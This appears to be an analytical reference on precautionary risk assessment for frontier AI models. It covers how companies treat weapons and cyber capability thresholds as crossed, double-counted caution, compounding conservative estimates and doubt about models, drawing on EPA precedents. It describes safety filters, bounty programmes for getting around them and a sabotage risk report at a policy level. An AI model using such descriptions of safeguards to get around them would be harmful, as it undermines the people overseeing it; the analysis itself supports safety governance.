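Companies make a similar adjustment when they apply the safeguards for a dangerous capability without having shown that the model has it. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out such a capability in Claude Opus 4 after its weapons-planning trial and other tests, so it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These include filters that block dangerous answers, vetting of users who want exemptions, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.

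Two months later, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and carries out tasks, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. The company defines that level as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and called the classification a precaution.

By September 2026 Anthropic was making this adjustment as a matter of routine. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having crossed the threshold for known weapons, and that the new model was generally more capable. The test results were mixed:

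- The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable.
- It scored 0.58 on virology questions that include images, compared with an average of 0.221 for experts.
- It met all the criteria for only 1 of 10 pathogens on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run. Anthropic's lowest level of concern requires all 10.

Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold, but in the summary at the front of the same document, it judged that the model "has" those capabilities. The safeguards are the same either way. The difference matters to anyone who uses the classification as evidence of what AI can do, because the summary's wording makes a precautionary judgment look like a finding.

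### When "cannot rule it out" is a good enough reason

The argument for treating a threshold as crossed depends on three premises:

- Missing a real danger would cost more than applying safeguards unnecessarily.
- The company can afford the safeguards.
- Testing can't settle the matter before the company has to decide.

The first two lead to the same kind of break-even rule as the earlier example of delaying a release. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *L* the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* their cost, applying them is worthwhile when

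*p* > *C*/*L*

"We can't rule it out" means only that the probability of a crossing, *p*, isn't close to zero. That justifies safeguards only when their burden is very small compared with the harm. In this illustrative table, each response would prevent 100 units of harm and *p* is 15%.

| Response | Cost | Break-even probability | Better choice at 15% | Most that a perfect test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
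| Filters the company already has | 1 | 1% | Apply | 0.85 |
| Wider filters that block much legitimate biology | 10 | 10% | Apply | 8.5 |
| A new level of security | 40 | 40% | Don't apply | 9 |
| Withholding the model until safeguards exist | 80 | 80% | Don't apply | 3 |

The same 15% probability justifies only the two least burdensome of the four responses. A more burdensome response can still be justified, because the next threshold usually concerns a worse danger. If the new level of security would prevent 1,000 units of harm, the break-even probability falls to 4%, so the company should apply it.

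The case for accepting needless safeguards to avoid missing a danger is weaker when the safeguards block work that would itself reduce risk, such as vaccine research or the repair of insecure software. For cybersecurity, Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1, the general-access version of Mythos 5.1, and acknowledged that its filters would keep blocking some harmless requests. It limited the damage by letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which helps defenders.

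The comparison also assumes that the safeguards work. If they stop only half the harm, *L* halves and the break-even probability doubles. During the eleven-month filter gap, Anthropic treated its leading models as dangerous enough to need filters, while 50,000 people used models without filters.

Anthropic and OpenAI could act on suspicion alone in 2025 because they could put the required safeguards in place in time for release. This may not be true of the next level. According to the security commentary, Anthropic's ASL-3 security isn't designed to stop national governments or sophisticated insiders, and the company believes that no frontier developer can yet stop them. If a threshold required security that could, a developer that treated the threshold as crossed would have to stop work until someone had developed that security. OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt further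 development if a model reached the "Critical" level, until it had specified adequate safeguards.

One way companies have responded to this problem is by delaying releases. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 from general release until it had stronger safeguards. Waiting is expensive, but it works if the company knows how to build what is missing.

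Another response is to accept only the less demanding obligations of the higher rating. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet its next threshold for autonomy, but described "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult". It still committed, for this model and later ones, to writing the sabotage risk report that its policy required for models above the threshold, so that it would not have to depend on what it called "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. This was an easy precaution because writing a report takes far less work than reaching a new level of security. The report also gave outsiders an argument to criticise, which a bare statement that the model was below the threshold would not have done.

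A company can also change the threshold. Until 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant groups. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may provide significant help but don't meet the new definition. Under the old wording, a company that treated every possible crossing as a real one would have had to act. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the new wording, which describes the danger more specifically. It also restricted Mythos 5.1's help with advanced biology anyway. But Mowshowitz worries that the new threshold covers only one route to a weapon. He also expects AI companies to rewrite or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

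Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. Because the most expensive safeguards may be only recommendations, a company with such a policy has less reason to avoid admitting that a model has crossed a threshold, but the admission also offers less protection.

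The last column of the table shows when a company whose tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous should try harder to find out. With the wider filters, a company that can't test loses 10 units whether or not the model is dangerous. With a perfect test, it would use the filters only in the 15% of cases where the model had crossed the threshold, for an average loss of 1.5, so the test is worth up to 8.5. For the filters the company already has, the test is worth less than 1, so it's reasonable to skip it. Without a test, the company would not adopt the new level of security and would accept an average loss of 15. A perfect test would reduce this to 6, the average loss from adopting the security in only 15% of cases.

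The value of a perfect test falls to 3 units when the decision is whether to withhold the model, because the drawbacks of withholding are so large that it would save only 20 units even if the model were certainly dangerous. A test is worth most when the company's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous is near the break-even point. Once a company has treated a threshold as crossed, however, it has less reason to develop better tests. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the safeguards are in place. This saves effort now, but if the safeguards later prove too restrictive, the company will have little evidence to justify relaxing them.

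Companies do not always treat an inconclusive result as crossing a threshold. In a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Those are fair criticisms, but Anthropic had similar doubts about its DNA-screening test and still gave the model the more dangerous classification in that case. The company could make such decisions more consistent by stating in advance the probability at which it would treat each threshold as crossed. That probability might be 1% if crossing the threshold would require only an inexpensive filter, and would probably be much higher if it would halt development. People outside the company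 could then argue about whether the higher figure was justified.

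## Counting the same caution more than once

An AI company may raise a risk estimate because it is uncertain, then treat a threshold as crossed for the same reason. Environmental regulators faced this problem long before AI companies did. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated a chemical's cancer risk by multiplying several quantities, and its staff chose cautious values for most of them. Critics thought the results were far too high, while defenders thought they were often about right. Most of the arguments on both sides also apply to AI.

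### Keeping caution out of the estimate

Nichols and Zeckhauser made the classic case against the EPA's practice in their 1986 article *The Perils of Prudence*. They first distinguish estimating a risk, which is mainly scientific work, from deciding what to do about it, which also takes political, ethical and economic judgement. An assessor who picks the higher of two plausible figures to be prudent makes one of those judgements where the decision-maker can't see it. EPA officials usually received only a "plausible upper bound", without the range or the most likely value.

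They next argue that hidden caution accumulates. EPA assessors often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, that someone spent a whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot, and that people respond like the most sensitive strain of test animal. Converting doses from mice to humans by surface area rather than weight raised the estimate about 13-fold. If a risk is the product of five factors and the assessor sets each at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times too high, even though no single choice looks extreme.

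If every estimate were 32 times too high, officials could still rank the hazards correctly. So the argument also depends on the exaggeration varying from one hazard to another. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two chemicals, one twice as dangerous as the other, whose risks the assessors overstate by factors of 2 and 10. The example below applies the same ratios to an illustrative AI company whose safety team has time to halve only one of two risks.

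| Risk | Expected harm | Multiplier for caution | Reported harm | Harm prevented by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 20 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| Biological attacks | 10 | 10 | 100 | 5 |

Biological attacks look 2.5 times as harmful as cyberattacks when they are really half as harmful, so the team works on biology and prevents 5 units of harm instead of 10. Such uneven adjustments are likely in practice because assessors tend to add the most caution to the risks they understand least. Nichols and Zeckhauser contrast car accidents, for which good statistics limit exaggeration, with carcinogens, for which competing estimates often differ 100-fold.

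Whether this does harm overall depends partly on the budget. Whipple considers two cases in *Dealing With Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*. If the resources for reducing risk are fixed, cautious estimates shift them towards uncertain risks and increase expected harm. If high estimates lead people to spend more in total, the extra caution may protect them. The number of specialist staff at an AI company is nearly fixed in the weeks before a release, so the first case is more worrying there.

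The EPA applied caution unevenly when it tightened its limit on lead in petrol in 1985. Critics warned that the change would increase emissions of benzene, a carcinogen. The agency used its usual cautious methods to estimate the harm from benzene, but its lead estimate counted only effects that researchers had documented near current exposures, and for heart disease it covered only white men aged 40 to 59. This made benzene look worse by comparison. It didn't change the decision, because even the cautious benzene estimate came to fewer than four cancers a year from service stations, while the lead limit might prevent 5,000 deaths a year.

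Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that assessors should report the range of estimates with a probability for each, and that officials should act on the expected value (called the best estimate here). Suppose there is a 90% chance that a chemical's cancer risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The best estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9 in 100,000. That is nearly twice the most likely figure, so acting on it still allows for the higher risk, but it is only about a fifth of the upper bound.

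Acting on upper bounds can even lead people to choose the more dangerous option. Chemical A has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of a risk of 1 in 1,000, so the best estimate of its risk is 1 in 20,000. Anyone who compares the worst cases will choose A and double their risk. Aversion to risk is no reason to prefer A, because both chemicals have the same two possible outcomes, cancer or no cancer.

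That last step is less secure for AI, where the feared outcome is one event that kills many people. Some writers hold that the loss grows with the square of the number killed at once, which would make 1,000 deaths in one accident as bad as a million separate deaths. Nichols and Zeckhauser are very sceptical of this, and add that even if it were true, it would justify giving large accidents more weight in the decision, not exaggerating their probability. The Dutch nuclear rule described earlier gives them more weight by dividing the acceptable probability by the square of the number of deaths. An assessor who raised the estimated probability of a large accident because it would be so terrible, and then compared it with the Dutch limit, would count the size of the accident twice.

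### Caution in both the estimate and the threshold

In a hypothetical example, a company's best estimate of the yearly chance that a model causes a disaster is 0.4%, and its action level is 1%, so it can release the model. The evaluation team worries that the tests missed something and triples the estimate to 1.2%. The policy team has the same worry and halves the action level to 0.5%. The company compares 1.2% with 0.5% and holds the model back. The two adjustments combine into a factor of 6 that nobody chose, and the company will now hold back any model with a best estimate above 0.17%.

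Tripling the estimate would have been enough to stop this model's release. The combined effect is easier to see with a model whose best estimate is 0.2%. The company would have released that model if just one of the teams had made its adjustment.

| Best estimate | No adjustment | Estimate tripled | Action level halved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | Release | Release | Release |
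| 0.2% | Release | Release | Release | Hold back |
| 0.4% | Release | Hold back | Release | Hold back |
| 0.6% | Release | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |

The factor of 6 also changes the company's values without discussion. An action level of 1% makes sense if a disaster would be 100 times as bad as holding the model back, while acting at 0.17% makes sense only if a disaster would be 600 times as bad. It may be that bad, but then the chief executive should openly set the action level at 0.17%.

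There may be good reason to apply two adjustments if each covers a different error. For example, the evaluation team might allow for abilities that the tests missed, while the policy team allows for the weeks it would take to withdraw a model. A simple check for double counting is to imagine that one of the problems has been fixed. If both teams would drop their adjustments if the tests were perfect, they were counting the same error.

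The remedy is to put each kind of caution in one place. Whipple describes a proposal that Talbot Page made in 1978 for chemicals whose potential harm far exceeds their benefits. Regulators would treat such a chemical as hazardous on "at least a reasonable doubt", rather than waiting until harm was more likely than not. This rule is very cautious, but it doesn't change the risk estimate. Assessors can't write such a rule themselves. In *What Should Be the Implications of Uncertainty, Variability, and Inherent "Biases"/"Conservatism"...* (1999), Hattis and Anderson, both career risk assessors, challenged risk managers to define their criteria for accepting or controlling risks.

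### How cautious inputs compound

Caution can also pile up inside the estimate, even when each assessor does something reasonable. Suppose a risk is the product of four independent factors, each of them lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that could easily be several times higher or lower than expected. Measure each factor in units of its own median, and let its 95th percentile be 3.16 (the square root of 10). If four assessors each report a 95th percentile and a fifth person multiplies the results, the answer is

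3.16⁴ = 100

times the median. This is not the 95th percentile of the product. On a bell curve the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of each factor's logarithm is

*σ* = ln(3.16)/1.645 = 0.70

Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms. The variances of independent quantities also add, so the standard deviation of the total is √4 × 0.70, or 1.40. The true 95th percentile of the product is therefore

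e^(1.645 × 1.40) = 10

times the median. The figure of 100 is ln(100)/1.40, or 3.29, standard deviations above the middle, which puts it near the 99.95th percentile. The assessors meant to accept a 1 in 20 chance that the true risk was higher than their figure, and ended up with about 1 in 2,000.

The error grows with the number of factors because it becomes less and less likely that all of them will be high at once.

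| Factors | Product of the 95th percentiles | True 95th percentile | Percentile actually reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 95th |
| 2 | 10 | 5.1 | 99th |
| 3 | 32 | 7.3 | 99.8th |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 99.95th |

To get the right answer by multiplying four values, the assessors would have to use roughly the 80th percentile of each factor, which is about 1.78 times its median.

The excess arises only if the factors are not perfectly correlated. If the four factors are perfectly correlated, they reach their 95th percentiles together. Their standard deviations then add directly, to 4 × 0.70 = 2.80, and the true 95th percentile is e^(1.645 × 2.80), or about 100, which is also the result of multiplying the four upper values.

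| Correlation between each pair of logarithms | True 95th percentile | Percentile of the figure 100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.95th | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 98th | 12 |
| 1 | 100 | 95th | 50 |

The last column shows that correlation also raises the best estimate. An assessor who replaces upper bounds with a simulation of independent factors can therefore overcorrect. *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995) warns that simulations can be too optimistic when the assessor doesn't know how the variables are correlated. In AI assessments the errors often have a common source, such as tests that failed to draw out what a model can do.

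Anthropic's range for the risk from novel biological weapons, about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 over a decade, matches the result of multiplying together the low ends of three ranges, and then the high ends, for ten groups. If each of the three ranges has a 90% chance of containing the truth, and the errors are lognormal and independent, the product has a 90% chance of lying between about 1 in 5,900 and 1 in 170, and 1 in 50 is near the 99.7th percentile. But the errors may well be related, since an assessor who overrates the technical difficulty would probably underestimate both how many groups will try and how many will succeed. The more closely the errors are related, the more reasonable 1 in 50 is as an upper bound.

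### What the published measurements found

Two papers set out this mathematics. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, showed that multiplying the same upper percentile of several independent inputs always gives a higher percentile of the product. The size of the excess depends on the number of inputs, the uncertainty in each and the percentile chosen. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared two ways of measuring this excess. One is the ratio of the multiplied figure to the correct percentile, which is 100/10 = 10 in the four-factor example. The other is the percentile that the multiplied figure reaches, here the 99.95th. Cullen applied both measures to five published simulations and found dramatic compounding in some cases and much less in others, so an assessor has to calculate the correction for each case rather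 than assume a standard one.

Most of the practical evidence comes from Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, pointed out that the EPA's guidance was more cautious than its policy required. The policy was that no more than 5–10% of the exposed population should face a cancer risk above the agency's goal after a clean-up. But assessors following the guidance would combine so many cautious assumptions that the clean-ups would protect people far more than that. This is the four-factor problem in an official document, since the method overshoots a stated aim of roughly the 90th or 95th percentile.

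Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, measured this effect at 141 Superfund sites by recalculating the risks with average values for three inputs: the concentration of the contaminant, how long people were exposed and how much they swallowed. The EPA's estimates were 27 times as high as the recalculated ones. Tripling each of the three inputs would produce the same factor, though tripling any one of them would hardly look extreme. They also found that with average values, more than 40% of the sites that required a clean-up would have moved into the range where the EPA could choose whether to require one.

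Choices between assumptions can compound, just as percentiles can. Nichols and Zeckhauser cite an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which analysts tried two options for each of three factors. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. The options included rival theories of how risk changes with dose, so better statistics on any one input would not have narrowed the range much.

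The harm done by the extra caution is harder to estimate. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Chemical Risk Assessment and Benefit-Cost Analysis Compatible?* (2016) argues that it can kill people, because money spent on an exaggerated risk is no longer available for housing, food and health care. It cites estimates that people will pay about $9 million to prevent one death, and that every $25 million of cost leads indirectly to one death. If an assessor overstates a risk tenfold, a regulator could spend $90 million for each life actually saved, which by these figures would cause 3.6 other deaths. The second estimate is contentious, however, and AI safeguards impose a different mix of costs, so the 3.6 figure should not be applied to AI.

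### Finkel's replies

The risk analyst Adam Finkel gives the most careful defence of caution in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (1994). He separates two complaints that critics tend to conflate. One is that an assessor is too prudent, which is a disagreement about values. The other is that an estimate is more cautious than the assessor intended, for instance because the assessor aimed for the 95th percentile and reached the 99.9th. Finkel calls the second problem misestimation and opposes it as much as the critics do. He accepts the compounding calculation but doubts that real assessments usually resemble it.

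Finkel's main mathematical point is that risks have lopsided distributions. A lognormal quantity can be many times higher than its median but can't fall below zero, so its mean, used here as the best estimate, is above its median. The mean is e^(*σ*²/2) times the median, which in the four-factor example is e^0.98, or 2.7. An assessor who multiplied four "typical" (median) values would therefore get less than 40% of the best estimate. The gap widens quickly as uncertainty grows. If an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, Finkel calculates that the mean is 14 times the median and the 90th percentile is 19 times the median, so the 90th percentile sounds very cautious but is only slightly above the best estimate. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average radon level was about 10 picocuries per litre, although only about one home in five had more than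 that.

Finkel uses this to answer the charge that caution cascades. If an input is so uncertain that its 95th percentile is no higher than its mean, using the 95th percentile adds no caution at all, and a longer chain of such inputs doesn't either. The reply is correct, but it needs very uncertain inputs. For a lognormal input, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the mean is

e^(1.645*σ* − *σ*²/2)

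In the four-factor example, this ratio is about 2.5 for each factor, so the product is still 37 times the best estimate. The ratio falls to 1 only when *σ* reaches 3.29, where the 95th percentile is more than 200 times the median. Uncertainty that wide is conceivable for the number of groups that will attempt a biological attack, but not for something like the average score in an uplift trial.

Nichols and Zeckhauser also want officials to use the mean, so this reply doesn't refute them, but it does count against anyone who replaces a cautious estimate with the most likely one. Froolow's *Dissolving AI Risk* comes close to doing that. It gives a best estimate of 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and emphasises that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. That can be true without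 being very reassuring, since Chemical B was 95% likely to be harmless and its risk was still 1 in 20,000.

Finkel's second reply is that assessments leave things out. In a 1989 article, he noted that assessors commonly ignored indirect exposure, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from hot shower water, and that models of how pollutants spread often predicted less pollution than people later measured. He also cited a comparison covering some of the two dozen or so substances with good data on both animals and humans, in which the cautious methods gave potencies fairly close to those observed in people. This comparison is important because it tests the final potency estimates instead of counting cautious steps, but it covers few substances and only the potency part of the assessment. Viscusi and colleagues changed other parts, so both findings can be right.

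The third reply is that people differ in susceptibility, whereas EPA assessors treated them as equally susceptible, like inbred laboratory rats. If a few people are far more susceptible than the rest, an estimate for the typical person understates the average risk. In 2009 a National Research Council panel advised the EPA to raise its potency estimates for all carcinogens about sevenfold for this reason, but Bogen argues that this bias doesn't exist.

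The same issue arises with people who might misuse AI. Suppose 99 out of 100 would-be attackers each have a 0.01% chance of success and the hundredth has a 5% chance. The average is 0.06%, six times the figure for a typical attacker. A company that tested its model only with typical novices would miss most of the risk. Even if it tripled its estimate to be cautious, the result would be only half the true average.

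Finkel also doubts that decision-makers can add the caution afterwards. If assessors pass on only a central estimate, decision-makers will probably apply some general safety factor, and the results will be haphazard. This illustrative table shows the effect of tripling the median of three lognormal risks.

| 95th percentile as a multiple of the median | Mean as a multiple of the median | Percentile reached by tripling the median |
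|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 99.5th |
| 10 | 2.7 | 78th |
| 100 | 50 | 65th |

Tripling is extremely cautious for the best-understood risk, but for the least understood, the tripled figure is only 6% of the best estimate. Finkel would rather hold the percentile constant, so that the allowance shrinks as knowledge improves. If research halved the uncertainty of every factor in the four-factor example, the 95th percentile would fall from 10 times the median to 3.2 times, but it would prove too low just as often. That is a good reason to give the decision-maker the whole distribution, which Nichols and Zeckhauser also recommend.

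### The National Academies debate

Finkel wrote his 1994 paper as an appendix to *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*, a report by a committee of the US National Academies on how the EPA should assess air pollutants. The committee had to consider what assessors should assume when scientists disagree about a basic question, such as whether low doses of a chemical cause any cancer. Finkel proposed "plausible conservatism", under which the EPA would rule out theories that knowledgeable scientists find implausible, then adopt the most cautious of the rest. It would switch to a less cautious theory only when scientists generally agreed that the current one was no longer plausible.

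A second appendix, the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, disagreed with Finkel. It accepted cautious assumptions as a starting point but considered his test for replacing them too strict. Its example was formaldehyde. The EPA's default method put the upper bound on cancer risk at 0.016 for air with one part per million. Measurements of how much formaldehyde reached the tissues of rats lowered this to 0.0028, and measurements in monkeys lowered it to 0.00033, almost a fiftyfold reduction in all. The appendix expressed concern that researchers would stop gathering new evidence if nearly everyone had to accept it before it counted.

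Finkel expected the reverse. He thought researchers already put more effort into theories that would lower estimates than into ones that would raise them, so a cautious starting point makes use of an existing incentive. In *The Pebble Remains in the Master's Hand*, Finkel and Gray (2021) likewise argue that using a cautious bound gives interested parties a reason to do more research. For AI, the interested party would be the company, which also carries out the assessment. A cautious default would give it a reason to run larger uplift trials, but only if someone else decided whether the results were good enough to replace the default.

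The two sides also argued over an industry group's analogy, which compared the EPA to someone who exaggerates how long a taxi to the airport will take. Finkel replied that a sensible traveller wants a cautious estimate because missing the plane is worse than waiting. His opponents answered that the traveller would rather know the possible delays and their probabilities, and decide for herself.

A short calculation helps here. Suppose each minute late is *k* times as bad as each minute early, and let *q* be the probability that the time she allows is enough. Allowing one more minute costs her 1 with probability *q* and saves her *k* with probability 1 − *q*. She should keep adding minutes until these balance, which happens when

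*q* = *k*/(*k* + 1)

If being late is 19 times as bad as being early, she should allow enough time for 95% of trips. Finkel is right that she needs a cautious figure, but as his opponents say, that figure depends on *k*, which she knows and her adviser doesn't. If the adviser quotes the 95th percentile without telling her and she then adds her own allowance, they have allowed twice for how bad it would be to miss the plane.

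AI companies face both kinds of decision. Choosing the size of a safety buffer is like choosing when to leave. The company has to pick an amount that will be enough most of the time, so a high percentile is appropriate. Deciding whether to release a model is more like choosing between the two chemicals. The company compares the probability of harm with a break-even level, so it needs the best estimate of that probability. Nichols and Zeckhauser's rule fits the release decision much better than the choice of buffer.

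The two appendices agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both recommended that assessors report distributions, and both opposed reporting only the average when one theory implied a serious risk and its rival implied none. The committee still couldn't agree on a principle for choosing defaults, and recommended none. Ten years later, EPA staff reviewed a new round of public comments and found the same split. The chemical industry's trade association said cautious assumptions could overstate risks by several orders of magnitude, while other commenters said the agency understated risks by studying one chemical at a time and overlooking vulnerable people.

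### Testing one AI assessment for repeated caution

Anthropic's May 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4 contains both kinds of adjustment. The uplift of 2.53 in the weapons-planning trial was below both of the company's bounds, 2.8 and 5, but the company applied stronger safeguards anyway. The table lists each step that could have changed the result and the error that caution at that step might cover.

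| Step | Direction | Size | Error it might cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a threshold for real attacks on a planning test | Probably cautious | Unknown | The test leaves out hands-on work |
| Setting the lower bound at 2.8 rather than 5 | Cautious | 1.8-fold | Not stated |
| Treating 2.53 as if it had reached 2.8 | Cautious | 1.1-fold | Noise from small groups |
| Using a ratio when the control group scored 25% | Incautious | Caps the uplift at 4 | None |
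| Leaving out any rise in the number of attempts | Incautious | Unknown | None |
| Testing people for two days at most | Probably incautious | Unknown | None |

The second and third steps together mean that Anthropic acted at about half the uplift it associated with significant additional risk. These two steps may count the same caution twice. If the company set the lower bound at 2.8, well below 5, partly because such trials are imprecise, it had already allowed for the noise before it decided that 2.53 was too close. If the gap between 2.8 and 5 covers only doubts about the threat analysis, the two steps cover different errors. Outsiders can't tell which is true because the threat analysis is unpublished. The first step concerns the difference between a plan and an attack, so it doesn't obviously repeat either of the others.

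Even if Anthropic did count the noise twice, this probably did little harm, because the company had the safeguards ready and the extra step was worth only about 10%. Double counting would matter more at a threshold where the alternative was to withhold the model.

The incautious steps could easily be as large as the cautious ones. Suppose that AI leads to 1.5 times as many attempts, and that people in the trial got only three-quarters of the benefit that a persistent attacker would. Leaving out both would understate the added risk by a factor of 1.5/0.75, or 2, which would exactly cancel the twofold caution. The company would then have reached a reasonable answer by luck. If it removed the double counting without correcting the omissions, its new estimate would be less accurate than the old one and would understate the risk. A reviewer who looks for repeated caution should therefore also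 look for missing risks.

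## Errors that no margin on the estimate can cover

Underestimating a risk is a different error from leaving it out. Suppose an assessor believes that a filter lets through 5% of dangerous requests when it lets through 15%. The calculation still includes the risk, so quadrupling the estimate to be safe would have covered the error. In Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap, however, the contractors' requests never reached the filter, so assuming a higher failure rate for the filter would not have accounted for them.

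*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) separates three parts of a risk assessment that can fail: the calculations, the model and the theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was a model failure. Its designers understood the relevant physics but left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4–8. Lord Kelvin's estimate from heat flow that the Earth was 20–40 million years old was a theory failure, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

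Doubling the upper prediction for Castle Bravo would have just covered the true yield, but only by luck. Even a tenfold margin on Kelvin's upper figure for the age of the Earth would have been far too small, because the Earth is more than 100 times as old as that. So a margin may happen to cover an error in the model or the theory, but the assessor can't use the model to work out how big the margin has to be.

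### Allowing for an unsound argument

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is really the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The full risk is

risk = (risk if sound × chance sound) + (risk if unsound × chance unsound)

Model doubt is the chance that a report's argument is unsound. In the paper's example, the report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but the model doubt is one in a thousand, and an unsound argument would leave a one in a thousand risk of catastrophe. Multiplying those two probabilities adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. A tenfold margin on the report's estimate would therefore raise the total risk by less than 1%.

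*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had co-written a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would create a dangerous black hole. Multiplying that figure by a billion billion would still give a negligible number. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the physicists are wrong about something, which a margin on the estimate doesn't cover.

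Error rates in published research give a rough idea of how often careful arguments are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals do. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Neither figure applies directly to a risk assessment, because many errors don't affect a paper's conclusion and many serious ones never lead to a retraction. But an assessor would need a good reason to put the chance that a long, new argument is wrong much below 1 in 1,000.

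The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. An analysis for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in the US, used around 30 steps to put the risk of a runaway reaction that would destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. For possible errors to contribute less than 2 in a billion to the total risk, the risk of disaster given an error would have to be below about 1 in 1.5 million.

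The Brookhaven argument did have a gap. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although anyone alive to make the argument must be on a planet that survived. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected argument gave a tighter upper bound on the risk, less than one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can therefore still have a true conclusion, which is the main reason not to treat doubt about a model as the probability of disaster.

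The formula matters most for very low estimates. Ord and colleagues note that if the modelled risk is already 10%, the same doubt might raise it only to 10.001%. They use this to answer the objection that doubt could just as well lower an estimate. Doubt could lower an estimate of one in a billion, but almost any other figure would be higher.

In the filter example from the start of this reference, the best estimate was 2.5 in a million per year, and two cautious inputs raised it to 40 in a million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the whole calculation is wrong, and that the yearly risk if it is wrong is also 1% (both figures are illustrative). The second part of the formula then adds 100 in a million, more than the cautious inputs added.

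Some readers object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous and the two risks cancel out. That reply doesn't work for AI, where companies find the mechanisms plausible enough to write risk reports about them. Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own method. Even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

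### The worst-case bound

The hardest number to supply is the risk if the argument is unsound. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood, Povyakalo and Wright (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, avoid having to estimate it. They consider an expert who claims that a system's probability of failure is no more than *y*, and who has a doubt *x* that the claim is true. In the worst case, the system fails for certain if the claim is false, and fails with probability *y* if it is true. The probability of failure is then at most

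*x* × 1 + (1 − *x*) × *y* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

If the claim is one in a million and the doubt is 1%, the bound is about 1%. The other rows show how the bound changes when the assessor changes each number.

| Claimed failure probability (*y*) | Doubt (*x*) | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1.0001% |
| 1 in 100,000, a tenfold margin | 1% | 1.001% |
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.1001% |

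A tenfold margin on the claim does almost nothing, while a tenfold reduction in doubt reduces the bound almost tenfold.

A margin can help only if the expert's doubt is about the size of the estimate. For example, an expert who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000,000 may be 99.9% confident that it is below 1 in 100,000. Making the weaker claim would then cut the bound on the overall failure probability from 1% to about 0.1%. But if the expert suspects that the analysis left out a way for the system to fail, the weaker claim is no more credible than the stronger one.

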